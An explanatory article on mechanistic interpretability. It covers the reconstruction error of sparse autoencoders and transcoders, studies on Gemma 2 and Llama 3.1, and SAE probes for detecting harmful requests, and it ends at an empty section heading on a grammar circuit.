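# Language model failures that no circuit or feature accounts for

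## Background: failures, features and reconstruction error

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers usually split a language model's internal activity into pieces that each have a meaning a person can state, then trace which pieces produced the output. The pieces never capture all of the activity. The cause of a wrong answer may lie in the part they miss, in which case the usual methods find no circuit (a set of connected model parts said to produce a behaviour) that accounts for the error.

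A failure here means an output that is wrong or unwanted by a stated standard, such as an incorrect sum or a response that does not follow an instruction. An unexplained output is not necessarily a failure, because researchers sometimes cannot explain correct outputs either. Much of what they know about unexplained activity comes from such cases.

### From a wrong answer to a number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one.

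Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in the form that interpretability researchers prefer. Each token position has its own vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as an embedding, which represents the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer works on what earlier layers have put there. An activation is the value of this vector, or of any other internal vector, on a particular input.

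Two kinds of layer add to the residual stream. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier token positions to the current one. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position (the attention pattern) and, separately, what to copy from those positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

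After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits. The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Transformers also rescale the stream before the unembedding, so the sum is exact only if the scaling factor is fixed at its value for the given prompt.

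Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris". The logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and a positive value means the model gives the wrong token the higher probability. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, a 2025 paper, explains that this measure is convenient because it equals the difference between the two log probabilities, since softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same sum. A logit difference of 2 makes "Paris" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Rome". The paper also treats the difference as a direction in the residual stream, found by subtracting the unembedding vector of "Rome" from that of "Paris". Projecting the output of any head or MLP layer onto this direction gives that component's direct contribution to the logit difference.

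The measure counts only direct contributions, so a head that writes something a later layer needs to produce "Paris" can still score zero. It also leaves out anything that raises both tokens equally, so it will not show why the model produced the name of a city at all. If the failure runs over a whole paragraph, as when the model doesn't follow an instruction, someone has to choose the token at which the wanted and unwanted outputs diverge.

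### Features, neurons and superposition

A sum over layers shows where a contribution came from but not what it means. To find the meaning, researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or output that the model represents internally. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a formula. If features have directions W₁, W₂, … and strengths x₁, x₂, …, then the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature in general, and offered three working definitions without committing to one.

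Neurons in language models seem rarely to stand for just one feature, which makes them harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The leading account of why neurons mix features is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. For example, three features can be placed in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers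 to zero recovers the correct answer. If the first two are active together, each reads ½ where it should read 1. Three features can therefore share two dimensions as long as they seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn arrangements of this kind. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. When five features had to fit into two dimensions and each was active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, at angles to one another. They say it is very unclear how far this applies to real networks.

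The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is one explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. The explanation adds the claims that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions. In October 2026, the newsletter Hyperdimensional reported that Nick Cammarata, who had helped to build this standard account, now thinks it is wrong and that neurons were readable all along.

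### Dictionaries and what they leave over

If features outnumber neurons, researchers have to find the directions by some other means. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that they train for this purpose. It takes an activation x, computes a long list of numbers of which nearly all are zero, and rebuilds x as a sum of the directions that belong to the nonzero entries. Each entry is a latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form, which in slightly simpler notation is:

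a = σ(E(x − b) + c)

SAE(x) = Da + b

Here a is the list of latents, E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + S(a)

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and S is a penalty on active latents. Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE sets to zero every latent below a learned threshold and pays a fixed price for each one that remains. A TopK SAE has no penalty term and simply keeps the k largest latents. The average number of active latents per activation has the name L0. A low L0 gives a short account of each activation, usually at some cost in accuracy.

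The part that the SAE misses is the reconstruction error:

x = SAE(x) + error

This equation holds for every activation and every dictionary because the error is defined as whatever makes it true, so it doesn't show what the error contains. The standard measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the total squared error over many activations divided by their total squared distance from the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the dictionary does no better than using the average activation every time. Because the measure is averaged over many tokens, the reconstruction of a particular prompt can be far better or worse.

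A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but instead of reconstructing an activation, it imitates an MLP layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input. Its error is the layer's true output minus the predicted one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, chose transcoders because their latents bridge the nonlinear step inside the MLP layer. One latent's influence on the input to another is then linear when attention patterns and rescaling factors are held fixed for one prompt. In their cross-layer version, each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

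The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a small 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5% with 10 million latents, 88 of them active per token. A transcoder with low error can still produce the right outputs by a different route from the one inside the model, and Ameisen and colleagues note that this is possible even with zero error on the training data. They call the units of their dictionary "features", but "latents" is the safer word because a unit may not match anything that the model uses.

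When researchers describe a circuit in terms of latents, they have to add the reconstruction error back in to match the model's actual activations. They do this with an error node, which carries the error and has no interpretation. Attribution graphs, which show how the active latents influenced each other and the output on one prompt, regularly include error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere". They have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so anyone tracing an output backwards has to stop on reaching one.

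The name "dark matter" for what dictionaries miss comes from a short note by Anthropic's Chris Olah in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He borrowed it from astronomy, where it refers to matter that nobody observes directly but whose influence shows. Olah's team had trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features. Some represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would require at least a hundred times as many features. Most of these would be so rare in text that extracting them may be effectively impossible.

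Olah's dark matter thus consisted of features that a much more efficient method might one day find. Later authors use the phrase more broadly. Engels and colleagues use it for the unexplained variance in activations, whatever it consists of, and Ameisen and colleagues use it for the mechanisms that their transcoders do not capture. The broader sense is more useful for describing failures because it does not assume that the unexplained part is made up of missing features.

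### How a small error can carry most of a failure

Suppose an activation is (4, 3, 1) and a dictionary holds only the first two axes. The reconstruction is (4, 3, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1). The squared length of the activation is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, and the error contributes 1 of that, or about 4%. By the usual standards this is a very good reconstruction. But if the output is a weighted sum of the three numbers, with weights 1, 1 and 10, it equals 4 + 3 + 10 = 17, and the error contributes 10 of that, or 59%.

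Suppose also that these 17 units favour the wrong token, while the rest of the model contributes 12 units in favour of the correct one. The logit difference is 17 − 12 = 5, so the model answers wrongly. Without the error, the difference would be 7 − 12 = −5, and the model would answer correctly. A researcher who looked only at the two latents would find just 7 units favouring the wrong token and would conclude that the model should have answered correctly.

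A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the model's output because the dictionary is trained on squared error, which counts a one-unit miss the same on every axis, whereas the later layers may depend heavily on one axis and ignore another. A large error can also have no effect. If the later layers gave three axes weights of 1, 1 and 0, an error along the third would contribute nothing, however large it was. So the fraction of variance unexplained cannot show by itself whether a dictionary has missed the cause of a particular failure.

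Engels and colleagues recount three studies of how much SAE errors matter for their size. Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions damaged next-token prediction more than random changes of the same length did, and he called the errors pathological. Two follow-up studies instead compared the errors with changes in the direction from one randomly chosen activation to another, and the gap disappeared. These results weaken the idea that SAE errors are especially harmful. The errors still do more damage than random noise of the same length, because models respond more strongly to changes that resemble real activations.

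### Three situations that look alike

When an analysis finds no cause for a failure, the cause may lie in a part of the model that nobody has decoded. The third axis in the example is a single, decisive cause of this kind, and it would show up at once in a dictionary that included it. The undecoded part may also be something other than a reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, hold attention patterns fixed and do not explain how the patterns arose. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, it correctly chose (B), 1945. Their graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as the right year, because that step ran through attention.

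The cause may also be spread across many components. Suppose the 17 units come from 17 components that contribute one unit each, with 12 units on the other side as before. Removing any one component reduces the logit difference from 5 to 4, so the answer stays wrong. Correcting it requires removing six. A researcher could label all 17 components, leaving no part of the cause unidentified, and still find none that determines the answer by itself.

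Redundancy makes such causes even harder to see. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss a technique that overwrites some of a model's activations with activations saved from a run on another prompt. If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, disabling one changes nothing, and a search that tests components one at a time will miss both. Real models have attention heads that do little until another head stops working, then take over its task. In one study they cite, these backups made up for about 70% of what the missing component had contributed, so the component appeared to matter less than a third as much as it did.

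The dictionary may also divide the cause in a misleading way. For example, the model might use a single feature whose direction combines the first two axes, while the dictionary has one latent for each axis. The dictionary would reconstruct this feature perfectly, but the analysis would report two causes, of 4 and 3 units, where the model has one of 7. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with the word "during". They looked for a latent that was active on all twelve, as a general latent for saying "during" would be, and found none.

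In feature splitting, one general latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In feature absorption, a general latent does not activate in cases where a more specific latent has taken over its role. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for cities in the United States except New York and Los Angeles. If a researcher relied on the label "US cities", the latent's inactivity on a prompt about New York would lead them to conclude wrongly that the model had not represented a city.

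It matters which of these situations applies because they call for different remedies. A larger dictionary may uncover a cause that a smaller one missed. It does little for a cause that many parts share, where the useful test is to remove parts in groups. It can make matters worse when the dictionary divides a cause badly, as in the "during" experiment, where the latents became less general as the transcoder grew. A cause is unlocalised if nobody has found it in an identified part, for whatever reason. It is distributed only if someone has shown that many parts share it and that none is decisive alone. A graph full of error nodes supports only the claim that a cause is unlocalised.

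Locating the cause of a failure may not explain it. An explanation identifies what would have changed the outcome and holds for new cases, while a description only summarises observations. The finding that the error supplied 10 of 17 units describes one run. It becomes part of an explanation once a researcher sets the third axis to zero, sees the wrong answer turn into the right one, and gets the same result on prompts that were not used to find the axis. Researchers usually run the first half of this test by overwriting activations, and Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two versions of it. Copying activations from a successful run into a failing one shows whether they are sufficient to restore the correct behaviour, and copying in the other direction shows whether they are necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.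 Attribution graphs are further from an explanation, since each one describes how a stand-in for the model processes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as sources of hypotheses, which they test by changing activations in the model itself.

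## What the dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 leave out

Anyone who suspects that the cause of a failure lies in the reconstruction error needs to know what that error usually contains. A wider dictionary (one with more latents) should help if the error consists mainly of features that the current dictionary has not learned, but width alone may not help if it consists of something else. Engels and colleagues investigated this by studying the errors that publicly available dictionaries make when reconstructing language models' activations on ordinary text. They did not study failures by the language models themselves.

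Earlier work had suggested that width has limits. Leo Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes and found that a power law plus a constant best described the squared error:

error(n) ≈ A·n^(−α) + c

Here n is the number of latents, and A, α and c are positive constants chosen to fit the data. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches c. Gao and colleagues speculated that c might come from parts of the activation with a dense structure, such as random noise, which no short sum of directions can reproduce.

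### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues used two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

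They first tried to predict the squared length of the error, ‖x − SAE(x)‖², with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries with weights fitted to data. The probe's score, R², is the share of the variation in squared error length that it accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe predicted well, with reported scores between 0.70 and 0.95, although the layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token or the length of the activation, did worse, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better than the probe.

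Next they tried to predict the error vector itself. They looked for the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to the error, on average over the data. This matrix divides the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = x − SAE(x) − Bx

The score for this prediction ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries, and was lower for wider dictionaries and those with more active latents. According to the paper's summary, about half of the error vector is linear.

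A feature missing from the dictionary can produce linear error. In the earlier example, the activation was (4, 3, 1) and the dictionary held only the first two axes. With this dictionary, the error on any activation is its third entry, so a matrix that keeps the third entry and sets the others to zero predicts the error perfectly.

Nonlinear error can arise even when the dictionary has the right direction. Suppose a latent stays at zero until its feature reaches a strength of 2, and reproduces the feature exactly from there on. Strengths of 0, 1 and 3 then leave errors of 0, 1 and 0, which no linear prediction can match exactly.

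The linear part reflects more than a difference in length. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If B had only learned to make up this difference, the error it predicted would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

### Why wider dictionaries may not be enough

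As a dictionary gets wider, its total error shrinks, and so does the share of that error that B can predict. In the middle layers, these two changes roughly cancel out, so the nonlinear part of the error, which B can't predict, stays about the same size. For example, if a dictionary leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and B predicts 60% of this error, the nonlinear part is 40% of 25%, or 10% of the total variance. If a wider dictionary leaves only 15% unexplained but B predicts just a third of that, the nonlinear part is still 10%.

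In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error was roughly constant across dictionaries whose widths span more than one order of magnitude, as long as the average number of active latents (L0) stayed the same. The error fell when L0 rose, but a higher L0 makes each activation's description longer and harder to read. In the other layers they examined, the error decreased somewhat with width, though Gemma Scope has too few dictionaries there to be sure.

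If the flat trend continues, increasing width alone will not remove the nonlinear error in those middle layers. The curve fitted to the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would also remain at very large widths. Both conclusions are extrapolations, since the measurements show only that the nonlinear error did not shrink over the range of widths Google had trained.

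A wider dictionary learns features that a narrower one lacks, and only the linear part of the error shrinks as it does. Engels and colleagues infer from this that the features still missing are mostly in the linear error.

Narrow and wide dictionaries also have their errors on the same tokens. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a larger dictionary's squared error on the same token. The prediction was less accurate when the dictionaries differed more in size, but it was still good overall. So if a small dictionary reconstructs a failing prompt badly, a larger one probably will too.

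### Whether the two parts differ in kind

To test whether the split reflects a real difference, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. They used the errors of one dictionary with 16,000 latents, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, because its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size. If the linear part contains more unlearned features, it should be easier to reconstruct. It was, with 54% of its variance left unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. But the gap is small and comes from a single dictionary, and both new SAEs missed more than half of the variance.

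They also compared how interpretable the new latents were. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent from text on which it was active, then used only that description to predict whether the latent would be active on other text. Across 1,000 latents from each SAE, the predictions for the linear error were about 5 percentage points more accurate. However, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights score about as well on such tests as SAEs trained on real language models. A high score is therefore possible without any learned features, and a 5-point gap is weak evidence about how many features each part contains.

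Their third test returns to predicting squared lengths. Suppose an activation x is a sum of features, each with its own direction y₁, y₂, … and each either off or on at a fixed strength s₁, s₂, … If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a probe with weights a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … predicts the squared length of x exactly. With strengths of 2 and 3 and both features on, a·x is 2² + 3² = 13, which is also the squared length of x. If only the first is on, both numbers are 4. The prediction is only approximate when strengths vary or directions overlap. So a vector is more likely to be a sum of features if its squared length is easy to predict.

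Across 329 dictionaries, a linear probe predicted the squared length of the activation almost perfectly, but it did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error. Engels and colleagues take this to suggest that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of features from the activation.

Finally, they measured how each part of the error affects the model's predictions. They replaced the activation with its reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error, and recorded the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Each part restored lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. The nonlinear error, which persists in wider dictionaries, therefore also affects what the model predicts.

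### What the nonlinear error might be

None of these tests counts unlearned features. The claim that the nonlinear error contains few of them is an inference, which Engels and colleagues support with a hypothesis about how activations are built. It divides the error into three terms:

error = unlearned features + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is the portion of the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. The introduced error consists of the SAE's mistakes about features it has learned, such as assigning them the wrong strengths or slightly wrong directions. On this account, the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

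The researchers tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In place of real activations, they used an SAE's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions. They then removed some latents to imitate unlearned features and added noise in two places to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise that stood in for it, and their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with its noise. When they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, the method did not work as expected. The successful test shows that the split can recover the three terms if real activations resemble SAE reconstructions, but whether they do is one of the questions at issue.

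Because of superposition, features that the dictionary hasn't learned can contribute to the nonlinear error. If the dictionary has learned only two of the three features at 120 degrees in a plane, a matrix that isolates the third would have to map the first two directions to zero. But the third direction equals minus the sum of the other two, so the matrix would map it to zero as well. A linear prediction can therefore recover at most part of the missing feature, and the rest counts as nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a linear map recovers missing features fully only if they lie in a subspace of their own. The more features a model packs into each layer, the less likely this is.

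### Attempts to reduce the error

If the SAE's encoder (the part that chooses the latents) makes mistakes, a better way of choosing latents should help. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the combination of directions that best fits each activation. The search could use only as many latents as the original encoder used. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search fixes easy, linear mistakes such as reconstructions that are too short.

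This result is some evidence against the hypothesis that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, since a better choice of latents and strengths should remove some of the SAE's mistakes. The hypothesis could still be true if the mistakes are in the directions themselves, which the search does not change, or if the search makes similar mistakes.

Other dictionaries have gained more from a better search. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several search methods on small dictionaries with 4,096 latents. The best, orthogonal matching pursuit, reduced the length of the error by 15 to 25% relative to the trained encoder, so the squared error fell by roughly 28 to 44%. These figures are for the total error, so we can't tell from them whether the nonlinear part would shrink.

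For the second repair, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of earlier components. Gemma Scope has separate dictionaries for these components, which are the attention and MLP outputs that enter the residual stream, and the stream one layer earlier. Each reconstruction predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

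The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the nonlinear error is defined partly from that reconstruction. The smaller figures could be useful for tracing circuits. Error nodes can carry a large part of a circuit's effect, as they do in a circuit for English grammar, and these predictions would connect a small part of each node to latents in earlier layers.

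### Newer dictionaries

These percentages come from a 2024 study of models that Google and Meta released that year, and dictionaries have changed since. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, Google's later collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3, whose models have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), its SAEs come in versions with target L0 ranges of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. Their training adds a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. This could change both the linear and the nonlinear error. Nobody appears to have published that split for Gemma Scope 2, so the Gemma 2 figures may not hold for it.

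*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports more recent measurements of the total error for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and a similar collection for Alibaba's Qwen models. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the nonlinear error was flat, a dictionary with 64,000 latents had about 13% less total error than one with 16,000 when about 40 latents were active. Doubling the number of active latents in the smaller dictionary reduced its error slightly more, by about 16%.

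### The dispute over "pathological" errors

Researchers have also disagreed about how much damage the error does for its size. Gurnee found that SAE errors changed a model's predictions more than random changes of equal length did. His random changes were isotropic, meaning they were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. An isotropic change might do little damage because much of it falls along directions that matter little to the model.

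Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried to design a more realistic comparison by moving an activation x towards another activation y, in the direction y − x. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out that this subtracts the original activation, so part of the damage comes from erasing what the model had computed for the current token. An SAE error does not necessarily do that. They therefore moved activations in the direction y − z, where y and z both come from other tokens. In a second version, y and z were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

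These comparisons used GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and about 2 million tokens of web text. The measure of change in the model's next-token probabilities was the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The results confirmed Gurnee's finding for isotropic noise, but the SAE errors no longer had an unusual effect when compared with the new baselines. In layer 6, SAEs with different L0 values changed the predictions by nearly the same amount as the random version of the baseline.

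The match was less consistent in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim write that it is still unclear why it varies. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears under a fairer baseline, which is slightly too strong.

The fairer baseline doesn't make the errors harmless. The difference between two real activations contains information that the model uses, so an error that disturbs the model about as much may contain such information too. This fits the Gemma 2 result, in which both parts of the error affected the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

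Lee and Heimersheim also included end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Their reconstruction errors are generally large, but replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions has little effect on its predictions.

A related experiment suggests that adding up latents leaves out some of the structure in real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared artificial activations built from SAE latents with activations that GPT-2 had produced. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes hardly affect the output. The artificial ones lacked these plateaus, even when the researchers matched statistical and geometric properties of the latents. Some of what a dictionary fails to describe may therefore lie in how latents combine.

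### Detecting harmful requests

Whether the leftover part matters in practice depends on what someone wants to read from the activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, which tested SAEs on detecting users' harmful intent from layer 20 activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused, so a poor score means that the detector misclassified prompts, not that Gemma gave bad answers.

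The training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with ordinary, harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection. The team added jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. To test whether a detector works out of distribution, they used a further 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

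They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the AUROC of a linear probe trained on the raw activations, then how much lower a probe scored when trained on an SAE's reconstructions.

| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kinds | New kinds of prompt |
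|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Using the reconstruction made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but it lowered the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95 on new kinds of prompt. On the new prompts, the probe on reconstructions ranked about one pair in twenty incorrectly, compared with roughly one in a thousand for the probe on raw activations.

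Detectors that used only a few latents also did worse than the probe on raw activations. The best single latent could not fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and did well on held-out prompts of the same kinds, but it was distinctly worse on new kinds of prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

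The team concluded that the SAEs discard information about harmful intent. That is a plausible reading of the table, but the reconstructions clearly kept enough information to separate the familiar prompts, so the probe may instead have learned a pattern that worked on those prompts and failed on others. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help to distinguish these explanations by showing whether the reconstructions still contain the relevant information.

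Smith and colleagues list several explanations for the failure of the sparse probes and guess that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. They may also represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signal. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the best latents for telling the two groups apart seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed such differences before training the final probes, and this also helped the raw-activation probes.

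Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing is a poor test of whether an SAE is complete. He argued that a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than one on the raw activations, even if the dictionary captured everything in them. He thought the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better if they depend on only a few sensible concepts. One of the team replied that the large gap still counts against SAEs, because it implies that they failed to find the right concepts.

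The objection weakens the evidence from the probes on a few latents, but it does not apply to the probes on reconstructions. If a dictionary captured everything, it would have no reconstruction error, and a probe on its output would score the same as one on the raw activations. The losses in the table are therefore the better evidence that what the dictionary leaves out can matter.

After these and similar results elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that they had spent most of 2024 on SAEs with "pretty mediocre metrics". The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained failures, where nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

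### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Harmful intent is only one concept, and it might be unusually difficult for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The competing methods used the raw activations.

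The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes helps someone who already has the other methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then recorded its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one of the answers rare. For training data with up to half of the labels wrong, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did not help.

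Probes improved when the dictionary had more active latents (a higher L0), but its width made little difference. The nonlinear error on Gemma 2 similarly stayed flat as width increased and fell as L0 rose, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. Across eight SAE architectures from 2023 and 2024, the more recent ones gave slightly better probing results, but the trend was not statistically significant. In an accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness on other tasks.

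SAEs can look better than they are when the comparison is weak. Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes using each latent's highest value in the prompt did slightly better than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their SAE probes, which used only the last token, outperformed the competing probes on 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest value over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the figure dropped to 8.7% when they also gave the competing probes a good way of combining information from the whole prompt.

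SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French. When the phrase itself was translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one at all, so its description was accurate for the data on which it had been tested but wrong in general.

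Feature absorption is another reason a latent may not activate on examples of its own concept. A latent's description can also be wrong from the start. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiments with wrong labels, translated prompts or new jailbreaks, but one result on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, partly supports it. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often didn't match the labels. They had three language models judge 1,000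 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for 25% of them.

On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent matched the majority's label more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression on the raw activations. A detector with only one latent has little capacity to learn the mistakes in its training labels. But logistic regression had picked out many of the same mislabelled sentences, so the researchers could have found the problem without an SAE.

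## A grammar circuit that depends on its error nodes

An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, so "The girl that the assistants hate" takes "goes" rather than "go". Gemma 2 2B usually picks the right form, but the circuit that researchers proposed doesn't fully explain how. Much of the circuit's effect runs through error nodes, and it works badly without them.

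### Building a sparse feature circuit

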